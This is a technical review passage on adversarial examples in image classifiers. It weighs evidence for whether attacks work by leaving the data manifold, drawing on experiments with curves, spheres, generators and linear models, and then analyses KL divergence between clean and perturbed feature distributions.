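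Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of the relabelling experiment, which they think need not contradict the one based on features. In their model, the first network's boundary runs a small distance $\epsilon$ from the manifold, and the attack pushes each image $2\epsilon$ across, to the far side. The second network's boundary first lines up with this displaced manifold, then bends back by $\epsilon$ to fit the new labels, and ends up about where the first one was. But with only one direction perpendicular to the manifold, the model seems to predict the same result for Nakkiran's bugs. They have also crossed the first network's boundary, yet training on them recovers no accuracy on ordinary images. To account for this, the model must specify which of the thousands of perpendicular directions different networks share, and why. In the feature account, they share the directions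 that predict the label.

Researchers disagree about what adversarial training does to a network. Ilyas and colleagues say it makes the network rely on different features, while Shamir and colleagues say it deepens the dimples in the decision boundary and changes the boundary's large-scale shape rather little. Measurements by Salvatore and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the dimple account, because adversarial training lowers the participation ratio from about 3,060 to about 250 in samples that start from pure noise, far from any natural image. Salvatore and colleagues also use this finding to argue against the feature account, saying that robust networks compress the whole region they assign to a class and don't merely ignore particular features. That objection seems weaker, because a network that stopped responding to thousands of faint patterns would probably show the same kind of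 compression.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to about where the perturbations point. A direction in which natural images never differ can't help to predict anything, so a predictive feature can't lie entirely outside the natural data. But the data manifold is probably a collection of separate surfaces, one or more for each class, with small offsets between them in directions perpendicular to all of them. Such an offset is off-manifold for any single image and still predicts the class. The model behind the dimension-gap theorem has this structure. Its cluster shifts $\zeta^{(r)}$ are the same in training and test data, they identify the cluster and therefore the label, and a small perturbation can cancel them. Haldar and colleagues call the weights that respond to the shifts dummy weights, because they carry none of the underlying signal. By the definition of Ilyas and colleagues,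 the shifts are useful features, and in the L-infinity norm they become easier to cancel as the dimension gap grows.

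## Testing whether adversarial examples leave the manifold

Testing whether an attacked image has left the data manifold requires knowing where the manifold is, and nobody knows this for photographs. Researchers have worked around this with models that estimate how probable an image is, generators trained to imitate the data, and artificial images drawn by a known formula. A learned model of the data makes errors too, and an attacker who searches hard for mistakes may find that model's mistakes instead of the classifier's. The manifold of artificial images is known exactly, but it may differ from the manifold of photographs in important ways.

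Random noise also moves inputs off the manifold, but it seldom fools a classifier. A test that gives the same result for noise and for attacks can therefore support only the weak form of the hypothesis (attacks leave the manifold), not the strong form (attacks work because they leave it).

### How probable attacked images are

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. This is a network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it, and multiplying its predictions gives a probability for the whole image:

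$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) .$$

A classifier with 92% accuracy was attacked in four ways, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. A PixelCNN that had no information about the classifier or the attacks assigned systematically lower probabilities to the attacked images than to clean ones.

Song and colleagues tested a single image by ranking its probability among those of the training images. If $T$ of the $N$ training images are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$. Images from the training distribution have uniformly distributed p-values. The p-values of clean test images were close to uniform, while those of attacked images clustered near zero. They concluded that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly through covariate shift, meaning the inputs come from a different distribution than the training data.

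Their own control experiment counts against that conclusion. They added random noise of up to eight brightness steps to each pixel value and set a threshold of improbability that only 175 of 10,000 clean test images exceeded. Of the noisy images, 9,874 exceeded it, yet the classifier still got 87.3% of the noisy images right. Two of the attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, look for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. They cut accuracy to 6% and 0%, but their images were harder to tell from clean ones than the noisy images were. The probability seems to depend mostly on the size of a perturbation, and much less on how far it reduces accuracy.

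Song and colleagues reply that a classifier's tolerance of noise comes from the network's built-in tendencies, not from the data. As evidence, they describe a classifier that uses the ordinary network for probable images and answers at random for improbable ones. By their estimate, it would classify 90.6% of clean images and 11.0% of noisy ones correctly. The example is sound, but it implies that the training data don't determine how a network behaves off the manifold, so something else must explain why real networks tolerate most off-manifold directions and fail badly in a few.

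They also used the PixelCNN to nudge suspicious images back towards higher probability before classifying them. Had this worked, it would have been evidence for the strong form, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that an attack designed against the defence cut accuracy to 9%.

### The angle at which attacks leave

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz and colleagues measured how far attacked images are from the manifold and in which direction they left it, neither of which can be inferred from a low probability. They made a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images, called FONTS, by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. Because they knew the formula that generates these images, they could take an attacked letter and search for the nearest image the formula can produce with the same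 letter and typeface. The distance between the two images is the attacked image's distance from the manifold.

The nearest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about the length of the perturbation. This means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They repeated the measurement on EMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters whose true manifold is unknown. They approximated that manifold with the flat surface through an image and its 50 nearest neighbours, and got the same result.

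Random noise would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. With the letter and typeface fixed, a FONTS image has 784 pixels but can vary in at most six ways, so a random perturbation moves it off the manifold by about 99.6% of the perturbation's length. For the 50-dimensional manifold, it is 97%. The measurement does rule out the possibility that attacks mostly travel along the manifold and leave it only slightly, but it otherwise supports only the weak form.

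### Adversarial examples on the manifold

In a more informative test from the same paper, Stutz and colleagues confined the attacker to the manifold and compared how more training data affected this attack and the unconstrained one.

Because a step along the manifold can change the true label, they call $\tilde{x}$ an on-manifold adversarial example for an image with label $y$ if the classifier $f$ gets it wrong while $y$ is still the most probable label under the true distribution:

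$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for all } y' \neq y .$$

To find such examples, they searched for a small change to an image's latent code that raised the classifier's loss on the decoded image. On FONTS, the decoder was the exact formula. On other datasets, they trained a separate generator for each class, so an attack starting from a 5 could produce only images that the generator of 5s could make. Successful on-manifold attacks were much harder to find than ordinary ones and changed the images in meaningful ways, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

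They then trained classifiers on 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the error on ordinary test images and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed, except in adversarially trained networks. The off-manifold hypothesis predicts this difference, because a network can learn more about the manifold from additional natural images but can't learn about the directions perpendicular to it.

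On photographs of faces, they also measured the average size of the perturbation and came to the same conclusion. This measure can show improvement even if an L-infinity budget of 0.3, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, is so large that ordinary attacks succeed almost regardless of training.

They infer that on-manifold adversarial examples are just generalisation errors, the mistakes any imperfect classifier makes on new data. Training on these examples improved accuracy on ordinary test images, most clearly on FONTS, where the manifold was exact. Ordinary adversarial training reduced it, and the network needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy. The link between test error and on-manifold attacks was weakest on Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to the generators producing images too unlike real mistakes.

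### Sixty-six million curves

Kindermans and Staats tested the strong form more directly than anyone else discussed here, without using a learned generator. Each image is a 60 by 60 pixel greyscale drawing of a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A latent code of 1,200 random numbers sets the amplitudes, frequencies and phases of 300 waves that together trace the curve. A program takes 100 points along the curve, checks for a crossing, and shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest point. Every step except the check is differentiable, so an attacker can follow gradients from the classifier's loss back to the latent code. The drawing depends only on 100 points in a plane, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions and the codimension is at least 3,400.

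The program can also compute the true label of any curve. Stutz and colleagues had to assume that the classes lie on separate manifolds, and Kindermans and Staats object that this assumption often fails, since some handwritten 1s and 7s are indistinguishable. An attacker may move a curve from one class into the other, and the program updates its label.

A standard 34-layer network, trained on 66 million curves and shown each one once, classified 98.75% of the test images correctly. The task is harder than it looks from that figure, since the same network reached 89.35% with 32,758 training images and 97.95% with about two million.

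A pixel attack with an L2 budget of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. The on-manifold attack perturbed the latent code instead. Of the nine budgets tested, from about 0.02 to 4.8, the most effective was 0.075, which left accuracy at 94.8%. Confining the attack to the manifold therefore caused over 90% fewer errors than the pixel attack.

The two budgets aren't directly comparable, because one measures pixel values and the other measures wave parameters. This is a lesser concern because the latent budgets ranged from changes too small to notice up to changes that redraw the curve. A more serious problem is that accuracy rose again at latent budgets above 0.075. This can't happen under a perfect attack, because a larger budget includes every error a smaller one can reach. The attack pushes the network away from its original answer, and a large change often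 makes the curve really cross itself or makes the case easier to judge. An attack that searched for disagreement between the network and the computed label would probably find more errors, so 94.8% is an upper bound, possibly a loose one.

The mistakes also differed in how difficult the curves were. The researchers measured difficulty by estimating how far each curve's latent code was from one with the opposite true label. About 6% of all curves were within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of the curves that the network got wrong without any attack. Curves this close to the opposite label are near-crossings, which people also find hard. On-manifold attacks also succeeded mostly on difficult curves, though the tendency was weaker. Pixel attacks worked on easy and difficult curves alike, including some with a large, obvious loop.

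### Thickening the manifold with noise

If the strong form is right, training a network on inputs around the manifold should also stop the attacks. To test this, Kindermans and Staats added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training, which they describe as inflating the manifold. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Most of the curves that still fooled the network were difficult, lying about as close to the true boundary as its ordinary test errors.

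This is the best evidence for the strong form, but the balloon image is a little misleading. In 3,600 dimensions the length of such noise is almost constant, and nearly all the training images were between 4.6 and 5.0 away from the clean drawing. The attack moved images by only 0.15. So the network never trained on images as close to a clean drawing as the attacked ones. Training on much more distant noisy images must have flattened its scores in between, which made it robust to the attack. That fits the mechanisms based on leftover weights and slow learning, but it also fits the view that networks rely on faint predictive patterns, since noise would obscure them. Artificial curves leave less room for such patterns than photographs do, but Kindermans and Staats accept that their results don't contradict this view.

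A repeat of the experiment used drawings of 120 by 120 pixels. The curves were no more complex, so the manifold's dimension did not increase, but its codimension rose to at least 14,200. Accuracy on clean images improved to 99.59%, and the best on-manifold attack reduced it only to 98.62%. But pixel attacks became more effective against a network trained without noise.

Noise training helped again, but less than it first appears. The large drawings have four times as many pixels, so changing each pixel by the same amount moves them twice as far in L2 as the small ones. A value of 0.15 on the small drawings should therefore be compared with 0.30 on the large ones.

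| Drawing size | L2 budget | Accuracy under pixel attack, with noise training |
|---|---|---|
| 60 by 60 | 0.15 | 92.84% |
| 120 by 120 | 0.15 | 96.50% |
| 120 by 120 | 0.30 | 88.52% |

For the same change per pixel, the error rate rose from about 7% to about 11%. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, because the volume the network has to learn around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack. They also point out that in earlier work, noise training protected classifiers of real photographs much less well.

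Raising the resolution made the network more robust along the manifold but less robust in pixel space. This result is hard to explain if both kinds of error have the same cause, but it is expected if they have separate causes and only one of those causes depends on the codimension.

### Errors on two spheres

The best-known counterexample to the off-manifold hypothesis comes from an even simpler dataset. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Their attack used PGD but rescaled the point to its original length after every step, so the point stayed on its own sphere and kept its true label.

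After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million test points, but the attack still found adversarial examples exactly on the manifold. The nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this follows from geometry. If a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, then the average distance $d$ from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

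$$d \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are farthest from everything else when they form a single cap around one pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, so even a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches almost that far. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. Doubling that distance requires cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000. Sixty networks of three different designs all came close to this limit.

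The spheres show that an adversarial example need not leave the manifold, so the strong form can't be true of every dataset. They are much weaker evidence about photographs, because each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space and only one direction leads off it, while an image manifold has at most a few hundred dimensions and thousands of directions lead off it. The effect also weakens as the dimension falls. In 100 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error was about 0.7, half the typical distance between two random points. Below 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, though some may have existed. If image manifolds have between 10 and 150 dimensions, the spheres give little reason to expect many nearby errors on them.

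Gilmer and colleagues themselves found that the limit does not explain why real classifiers are so fragile. For a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. They then constructed a hypothetical error set that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59, by placing the errors along a direction in which the digits vary a lot. The number of errors on the manifold therefore doesn't require a digit classifier to be this fragile.

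#### Too little data, or the wrong network

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether more data would remove the errors on the spheres, using a network that squares its hidden units so that its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. Such a boundary separates the spheres perfectly if all 500 of its coefficients lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. The network got every coefficient right and had no adversarial examples when it was trained on an unlimited supply of points, but it got more than 300 coefficients wrong when it was trained on one million. These mistakes nearly cancelled on a typical point, which kept the estimated error rate below one in ten billion, but an attacker could still find errors by moving a point along the badly fitted axes.

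So undersampling can cause on-manifold errors, but how much data is enough depends on the method. The ordinary network still had errors after 50 million points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that should classify the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, from a modest amount of data. It uses the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always about $\sqrt{2}$ times its radius apart. If we link every pair of points separated by at most slightly more than $\sqrt{2}$ times the inner sphere's radius, the points on the inner sphere all link up and the points on the outer sphere stay isolated. This method relies on the geometry of spheres, and nobody has a comparable shortcut for photographs.

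### Attacks through learned generators

Xiao and colleagues made the most direct case against the hypothesis on real images. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* they perturbed the latent codes of learned generators, much as Stutz and colleagues had, and compared these attacks with ordinary PGD. They report that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, but for networks with ordinary training, their figures support this only on CIFAR-10. The first row of the table gives the result of Kindermans and Staats for comparison.

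| Data | Source of the manifold | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, pixel attack | Accuracy, on-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | exact formula | 98.75% | 12.86% | 94.8% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | learned generator | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | learned generator | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| ImageNet | learned generator | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |

Even so, the on-manifold column is a puzzle. With an exact manifold the attack barely works, and with a learned one it is devastating.

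Unequal budgets are part of the answer. Xiao and colleagues allowed the latent code to change by 1 on digits, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet, and chose these limits based on how good the generated images still looked. These limits cannot be converted to a pixel budget of 8/255, and they acknowledge that the resulting image can be far from the original. An attack allowed to change an image visibly should succeed more often than one that is not, regardless of where the manifold lies.

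The generators are probably a bigger part of the explanation. A generator's images lie on its own manifold, which only approximates the real one. Passing a photograph through an encoder and a generator alters it even before the attack. The attacker then searches the generator's whole range for images that the classifier gets wrong, and is likely to find them among blurred or malformed images. For example, Stutz and colleagues found that some of their supposedly on-manifold letters were irregular shapes that the true formula would not produce. Training a generator on one class also doesn't guarantee that an attacked image still belongs to that class. Kindermans and Staats could check the label after every attack, but Xiao and colleagues could not.

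Undersampling also contributes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, whereas the curves experiment used 66 million images for two classes. The results of Stutz and colleagues imply that a network trained on so little data should make many real errors on the manifold. But undersampling alone can't explain an accuracy of 3.41% when the same network classifies 91.80% of new test images correctly, unless those errors are spread remarkably evenly around the manifold.

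The gap is much clearer on adversarially trained networks. Training against PGD raised accuracy under PGD to 95.51% on digits, 50.18% on CIFAR-10 and 38.88% on ImageNet, but the generator attack still cut accuracy to 15.53%, 8.51% and 7.23%. Training against the generator attack left accuracy under PGD at about 3% or less on all three. Xiao and colleagues reasonably see this as a reason to take on-manifold examples more seriously. If anything, the results support the off-manifold hypothesis, because training against one kind of attack gives little protection against the other, as one would expect if they exploit different weaknesses.

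#### High-variance directions at an equal budget

A second experiment in the same paper avoids both the generators and the unequal budgets. Xiao and colleagues computed the principal directions of the training images in each class and confined a pixel attack to a subset of them, with the same L2 budget each time. Restricting the attack to the 500 directions in which the images vary most reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.14% to 12%. Restricting it to the 500 directions in which they vary least reduced accuracy to 22%. An unrestricted attack lowered it to 5.27%.

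This is not strong evidence against the hypothesis, because the high-variance directions can include many that leave the manifold. A curved, low-dimensional surface can extend into many straight directions, just as a coiled wire is one-dimensional but takes up three dimensions of space. If the images of one class have about 20 dimensions, a random perturbation within the top 500 directions still has about 96% of its squared length off the manifold, so both attacks were probably mostly off-manifold. The experiment counts against a simple version of the slow-learning account, in which networks should be weakest where the data vary least. It agrees better with the dimension-gap theorem of Haldar and colleagues, in which leaving the manifold gives an attacker no advantage when perturbation size is measured in L2.

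Xiao and colleagues report a similar result for an adversarially trained network. However, for 1,000 directions they give accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% and assign the lower one to the low-variance directions, which contradicts their conclusion. They probably swapped the two labels.

Their theory also supports the off-manifold view more than the paper's emphasis suggests. They model each class as a Gaussian cloud and measure loss by how improbable a point is. When the cloud is flat in some directions, an ordinary attacker can increase the loss without limit by moving off it, while an attacker who stays within it can increase the loss only by a limited amount. This is almost true by definition, since a point outside a perfectly flat cloud has zero probability. We can therefore infer little from it about when a classifier would change its answer.

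### Attacks that keep the true label

The experiments above don't separate whether an attack stays on the manifold from whether it preserves the true label. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) isolates the question of label preservation in a case simple enough to solve exactly. The true labels come from a linear rule with weights $w_\star$, and a model has learned slightly different weights $\hat{w}$. The paper calls an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer but leaves the score under the true rule unchanged. This is stricter than preserving the label, so the results understate how many label-preserving attacks exist.

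A consistent attack can't move an input along $w_\star$ at all, so it can exploit only $\hat{w}_\perp$, the part of the model's weights at right angles to the true ones. With an L2 budget $\epsilon$, one exists for an input $x$ exactly when

$$\epsilon\, \|\hat{w}_\perp\|_2 \geq |\langle \hat{w}, x\rangle| .$$

For an unrestricted attack, the full length $\|\hat{w}\|_2$ replaces $\|\hat{w}_\perp\|_2$. The closer the model is to the true rule, the larger the budget a consistent attack needs relative to an unrestricted one. It needs 2.3 times the budget when the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights is 0.9, and 7 times when the cosine is 0.99.

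In the main setting, the data vary equally in all directions and fill the whole space, so there is no manifold to leave. Consistent attacks still exist, and for a fixed budget their existence becomes almost certain as the number of dimensions grows. As the number of examples per dimension rises, errors from consistent attacks fall faster than errors from unrestricted ones, but they don't disappear, because even the best possible estimator never matches the true rule exactly. Like the spheres example, this result proves that small, label-preserving attacks can arise from imperfect learning alone.

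When the data vary more in some directions than in others, the same analysis shows what leaving the manifold adds. For Gaussian data with covariance $\Sigma$, Vilucchio and colleagues find that the share of inputs open to a consistent attack is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\,\|\hat{w}_\perp\|_2}{\sqrt{\hat{w}^\top \Sigma\, \hat{w}}}\right) - 1 .$$

The denominator is the typical size of the model's score. A weight in a direction where the data never vary increases the numerator but not the denominator, so it makes attacks easier without changing any answer on clean data.

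Suppose, for example, that the data have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 20 directions and do not vary in the other 3,052, and that the true rule uses only the 20. Let the model's weights in those 20 directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.99 with the true rule. If the model has no weights in the remaining directions, an attacker needs a budget of about 4.8 to fool it on half of all inputs, which is more than the typical length of an input. If the model also has leftover weights of 0.05 in each of the 3,052 off-manifold directions, the budget falls to 0.24, a twentieth as large, but accuracy on clean data does not change.

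Vilucchio and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in data whose variance falls off gradually from one direction to the next. A model was more vulnerable when its misplaced weights lay in the low-variance directions than when they lay in the high-variance ones.

They also analysed an attacker who can change only a latent code, which a linear map and some noise turn into the input. Weights in directions that the latent code can't reach don't help this attacker, and they make the attack harder by adding to the typical size of the score that the attacker has to overcome. But an attacker who can change the input directly can exploit those weights. A model can therefore be robust to the first attacker and fragile to the second, as the networks of Kindermans and Staats were.

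### How far each form of the hypothesis holds

The weak form is true for image classifiers. Typical attacks leave the manifold, and no test on images has produced evidence against this. But nearly every other perturbation also leaves the manifold, whether or not it is harmful. The weak form would fail only for data that fill most of the space around them, as the spheres do.

The strong form of the off-manifold claim is false in general, because the spheres and the linear classifiers have adversarial examples where there is little or no room off the manifold. A narrower version has good support. When low-dimensional data lie in a high-dimensional space and are plentiful enough for a network to learn them well, most of the errors that small pixel attacks cause depend on leaving the manifold. The curves meet all these conditions, and over 90% of the errors there depended on leaving it.

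Photographs probably meet the conditions on dimension but certainly fail the one on data. The curves figure is therefore a poor estimate for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where a network makes many more mistakes on the manifold. A fairer comparison would attack a network trained on 32,758 curves, which classifies clean images about as accurately as a CIFAR-10 classifier does. That network would probably have more on-manifold errors than the one trained on 66 million, and the share due to leaving the manifold would be lower, though a small share would be surprising. More training data reduced on-manifold errors in every experiment that varied the amount, but in Stutz and colleagues' experiments it left ordinary pixel attacks about as effective as before.

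## Comparing clean and perturbed features with KL divergence

Measuring how far an attack moves an image off the manifold requires an exact formula for the images or a learned generator. An easier approach is to collect the classifier's feature vectors for clean and attacked images, and measure how far apart the two collections are using the KL divergence. A large divergence may mean that the attacked images have left the data manifold, but it also depends on the encoder, how the images are grouped, and the estimation method. Any of these can affect the divergence more than leaving the manifold does.

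### The procedure

The experimenter first picks a layer, commonly the last hidden layer, just before the class scores. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, this layer has 512 units. The experimenter then runs clean and attacked images through the network, records two sets of feature vectors, estimates a probability distribution for each set, and computes the KL divergence between the distributions.

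Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, used this procedure to compare training images with test images. Density estimates worked poorly on the raw features, which had hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they first mapped both sets to a few dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed for visualising data. They then estimated each set's density by summing small Gaussians centred on its points, and integrated numerically, one class at a time. They call the result only a rough characterisation. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*, compared clean features with perturbed ones. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two sets apart instead of estimating their densities.

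The encoder has to be the same function for the clean and perturbed images. In training mode, batch normalisation changes the function between batches because it rescales each batch by that batch's own mean and variance, which removes part of any shift shared by a whole attacked batch. Comparing only the successful attacks with all the clean images is also a mistake, because images near a decision boundary are easier to attack and the two sets would differ even without a perturbation.

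Write $p$ for the density of the attacked features and $q$ for the density of the clean ones. The KL divergence of the attacked distribution $P$ from the clean distribution $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \int p(z)\,\ln\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,dz .$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is the average, over attacked features, of the log of how much more probable each one is under the attacked distribution $P$ than under the clean distribution $Q$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. At 12.5 nats, a typical attacked feature is about 270,000 times more probable under $P$ than under $Q$. The divergence also determines how quickly detection can improve with more data. If a test must decide whether $n$ feature vectors are all clean or all attacked, with a fixed chance of missing an attack, Stein's lemma shows that the lowest achievable false-alarm rate shrinks roughly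 as $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$.

For two Gaussians in $d$ dimensions, with means $\mu_P, \mu_Q$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_P, \Sigma_Q$, the integral has a closed form, which *Diffusion Models* (2025) derives:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \tfrac12\left( \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_Q^{-1}\Sigma_P) + (\mu_Q-\mu_P)^\top \Sigma_Q^{-1}(\mu_Q-\mu_P) - d + \ln\frac{\det\Sigma_Q}{\det\Sigma_P}\right).$$

If the attack shifts the mean but doesn't change the covariance, only the middle term remains. The divergence is then half the squared length of the shift, with length measured in standard deviations of the clean data.

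### A shift across the data and a shift along it

Gaussian data in a plane might have a standard deviation of 1 along a line, which is the manifold, and 0.01 across it from ordinary variation. An attack that shifts every point by 0.05 across the line moves it five standard deviations, so the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed data is $5^2/2 = 12.5$ nats. The same shift along the line gives $0.05^2/2 = 0.00125$ nats, one ten-thousandth as much. KL divergence seems like the right tool in this example because it weights a shift by how unusual it is for the data.

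The same shift produces a larger divergence when the data lie closer to the line. With a spread of 0.001 across the line, the divergence is 1,250 nats. With no spread, it is infinite, because the KL divergence is infinite whenever $P$ gives some probability to a region that has none under $Q$. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) state the general case in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. If two distributions lie on manifolds with fewer dimensions than the space, and the manifolds don't line up along any stretch, then the divergence is infinite in both directions, however close together the manifolds lie.

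Adding Gaussian noise to images also makes their KL divergence from clean images infinite, because the noise spreads them over the whole pixel space, where the clean manifold has zero volume. An idealised KL divergence in pixel space therefore can't distinguish an attack from noise that the classifier tolerates.

*Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2026) avoids infinite divergence by adding a little white noise to every input before estimating. This makes the true divergence finite, but its size then depends on the noise. For an image that moves 1.74 off a flat manifold, the largest L2 distance that a budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10, the divergence is about 150 nats if the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 15,000 nats if it is 0.01. The paper compares classes with one another, not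 clean images with attacked ones, and its estimates stopped changing once the noise fell below 0.001. Where the true divergence without noise is infinite, such a plateau probably reflects the estimator's limited resolution, because the distances between neighbouring samples stop shrinking even as the noise continues to shrink.

### What the encoder does to the divergence

Moving to feature space can't increase the divergence. This is the data-processing inequality, one of the standard properties that van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect. *Rényi divergence and the central limit theorem* (2016) gives it for any measurable map, a condition that every ordinary network meets. The reason is simple: anyone who can tell two distributions apart from the features could do it from the inputs, by computing the features first. The chain rule for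 KL shows how much gets lost. If $X$ is the input and $Z=\phi(X)$ its features, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_X\|Q_X) = \mathrm{KL}(P_Z\|Q_Z) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_Z}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{X\mid z}\|Q_{X\mid z})\big].$$

The last term is never negative. It is the difference that remains among inputs with identical features, which the encoder has merged.

The loss can be large. For handwritten digits, Aksoy and colleagues estimated that the average divergence between one digit and all the others fell from 258.8 bits in the raw images to 14.8 bits at the output of a small fully connected network.

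Each layer is a function of the one before it, so the true divergence can only stay level or fall with depth. If the estimate rises from one layer to the next, the rise is estimation error. This guarantee doesn't cover the t-SNE step of Zhang and colleagues, because t-SNE places each point by reference to all the others and so isn't a fixed function of the features.

To see what a feature keeps, suppose that in the example above the encoder outputs a single number, $z = x_1 + w x_2$, where $x_1$ runs along the line and $x_2$ across it. The attack across the line moves this feature by $0.05w$, and the feature's variance is $1 + 0.0001w^2$, so

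$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{(0.05\,w)^2}{2\,(1+0.0001\,w^2)} .$$

A feature that ignores the cross direction ($w=0$) gives a KL of 0 nats. A weight of 10 gives 0.12 nats and a weight of 100 gives 6.25, and no weight gives more than the 12.5 nats of the input. The attacked points, and therefore their distances from the line, are the same in every case. Feature KL therefore measures the encoder's sensitivity as well as the departure from the data. A robust network may have a low feature KL only because it responds less to perturbations that are just as far off the manifold.

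Sensitivity here means how strongly the encoder mixes a direction into the features it keeps, not just how much it scales that direction. An encoder that outputs both coordinates keeps the full 12.5 nats, even if it multiplies the second by 100 or by 0.01, because an invertible map preserves KL divergence. KL estimates do depend on scale, though. If the encoder shrinks the second coordinate by a factor of 100 and the estimator then adds noise of 0.001 to each feature for numerical stability, the 12.5 nats fall to 0.12.

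The divergence also counts changes that don't affect the prediction. If the last layer turns 512 features into ten class scores, at most ten directions in feature space can change the scores. Softmax, which converts scores to probabilities, ignores a constant added to all of them, so only nine directions can change the probabilities. A shift in any of the other 503 directions doesn't change the prediction but counts in full towards the feature KL.

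The KL divergence between clean and perturbed images can be infinite in feature space as well as in pixel space, because the features of natural images also form a low-dimensional set. Unless the encoder maps perturbed images onto that same set, the true divergence is infinite, and the size of the finite values people report comes from the estimator's smoothing.

### Shifts that stay on the manifold, and classes that swap

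An attack can raise the divergence without moving features off the manifold. In the example, a shift of 1 along the line produces a divergence of 0.5 nats, the same as a shift of 0.01 across it. Each point shifted along the line is still typical of the clean data, so the divergence reflects only the shift of the distribution as a whole.

A targeted attack can also increase the KL divergence without making any single feature vector unusual. Suppose an attack on a ten-class problem gives every image the features of an ordinary cat, so that the perturbed features have the same distribution as clean cat features. If the classes are equally common and don't overlap in feature space, the perturbed distribution is ten times as dense as the clean one in the cat region and zero elsewhere. Its KL divergence from the clean distribution is therefore $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats.

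The opposite failure is worse, because the overall KL can miss an attack that ruins accuracy. If two equally common classes have features centred at +2 and −2, each with a variance of 1, a classifier that splits them at zero is right 97.7% of the time. An attack that makes the classes swap places cuts this to 2.3%. The overall distribution of features doesn't change, so the overall KL is 0. Within each class, though, the mean moves by four standard deviations, and the KL is $4^2/2 = 8$ nats. KL is jointly convex, so if an attack leaves the class proportions alone, the overall KL can't exceed the average KL within classes. A nonzero overall KL therefore means that at least one class has changed.

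All these figures compare populations, so they don't show how far any particular image's features moved. Some training methods use a KL divergence for each image separately. It can be between the network's output probabilities before and after the attack or, in *Manifold Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2018), between two Gaussian mixtures built from the image's features. The population divergence discussed here can't be inferred from these per-image values.

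### The choice of direction

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the two directions can differ by a factor of ten or more. Real attacks push different images different ways, so suppose the attack in the plane leaves the mean unchanged but increases the standard deviation across the line from 0.01 to 0.05. The divergence of attacked from clean is then 10.4 nats, and the divergence of clean from attacked is 1.1 nats.

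The gap widens if the attack affects only some of the images. Suppose it moves a tenth of them by ten standard deviations. The divergence of attacked from clean is about 4.7 nats, because it averages over attacked features, some of which are extremely improbable under the clean distribution. The divergence of clean from attacked can't exceed $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.1$ nats, because the attacked density is at least nine-tenths of the clean density everywhere.

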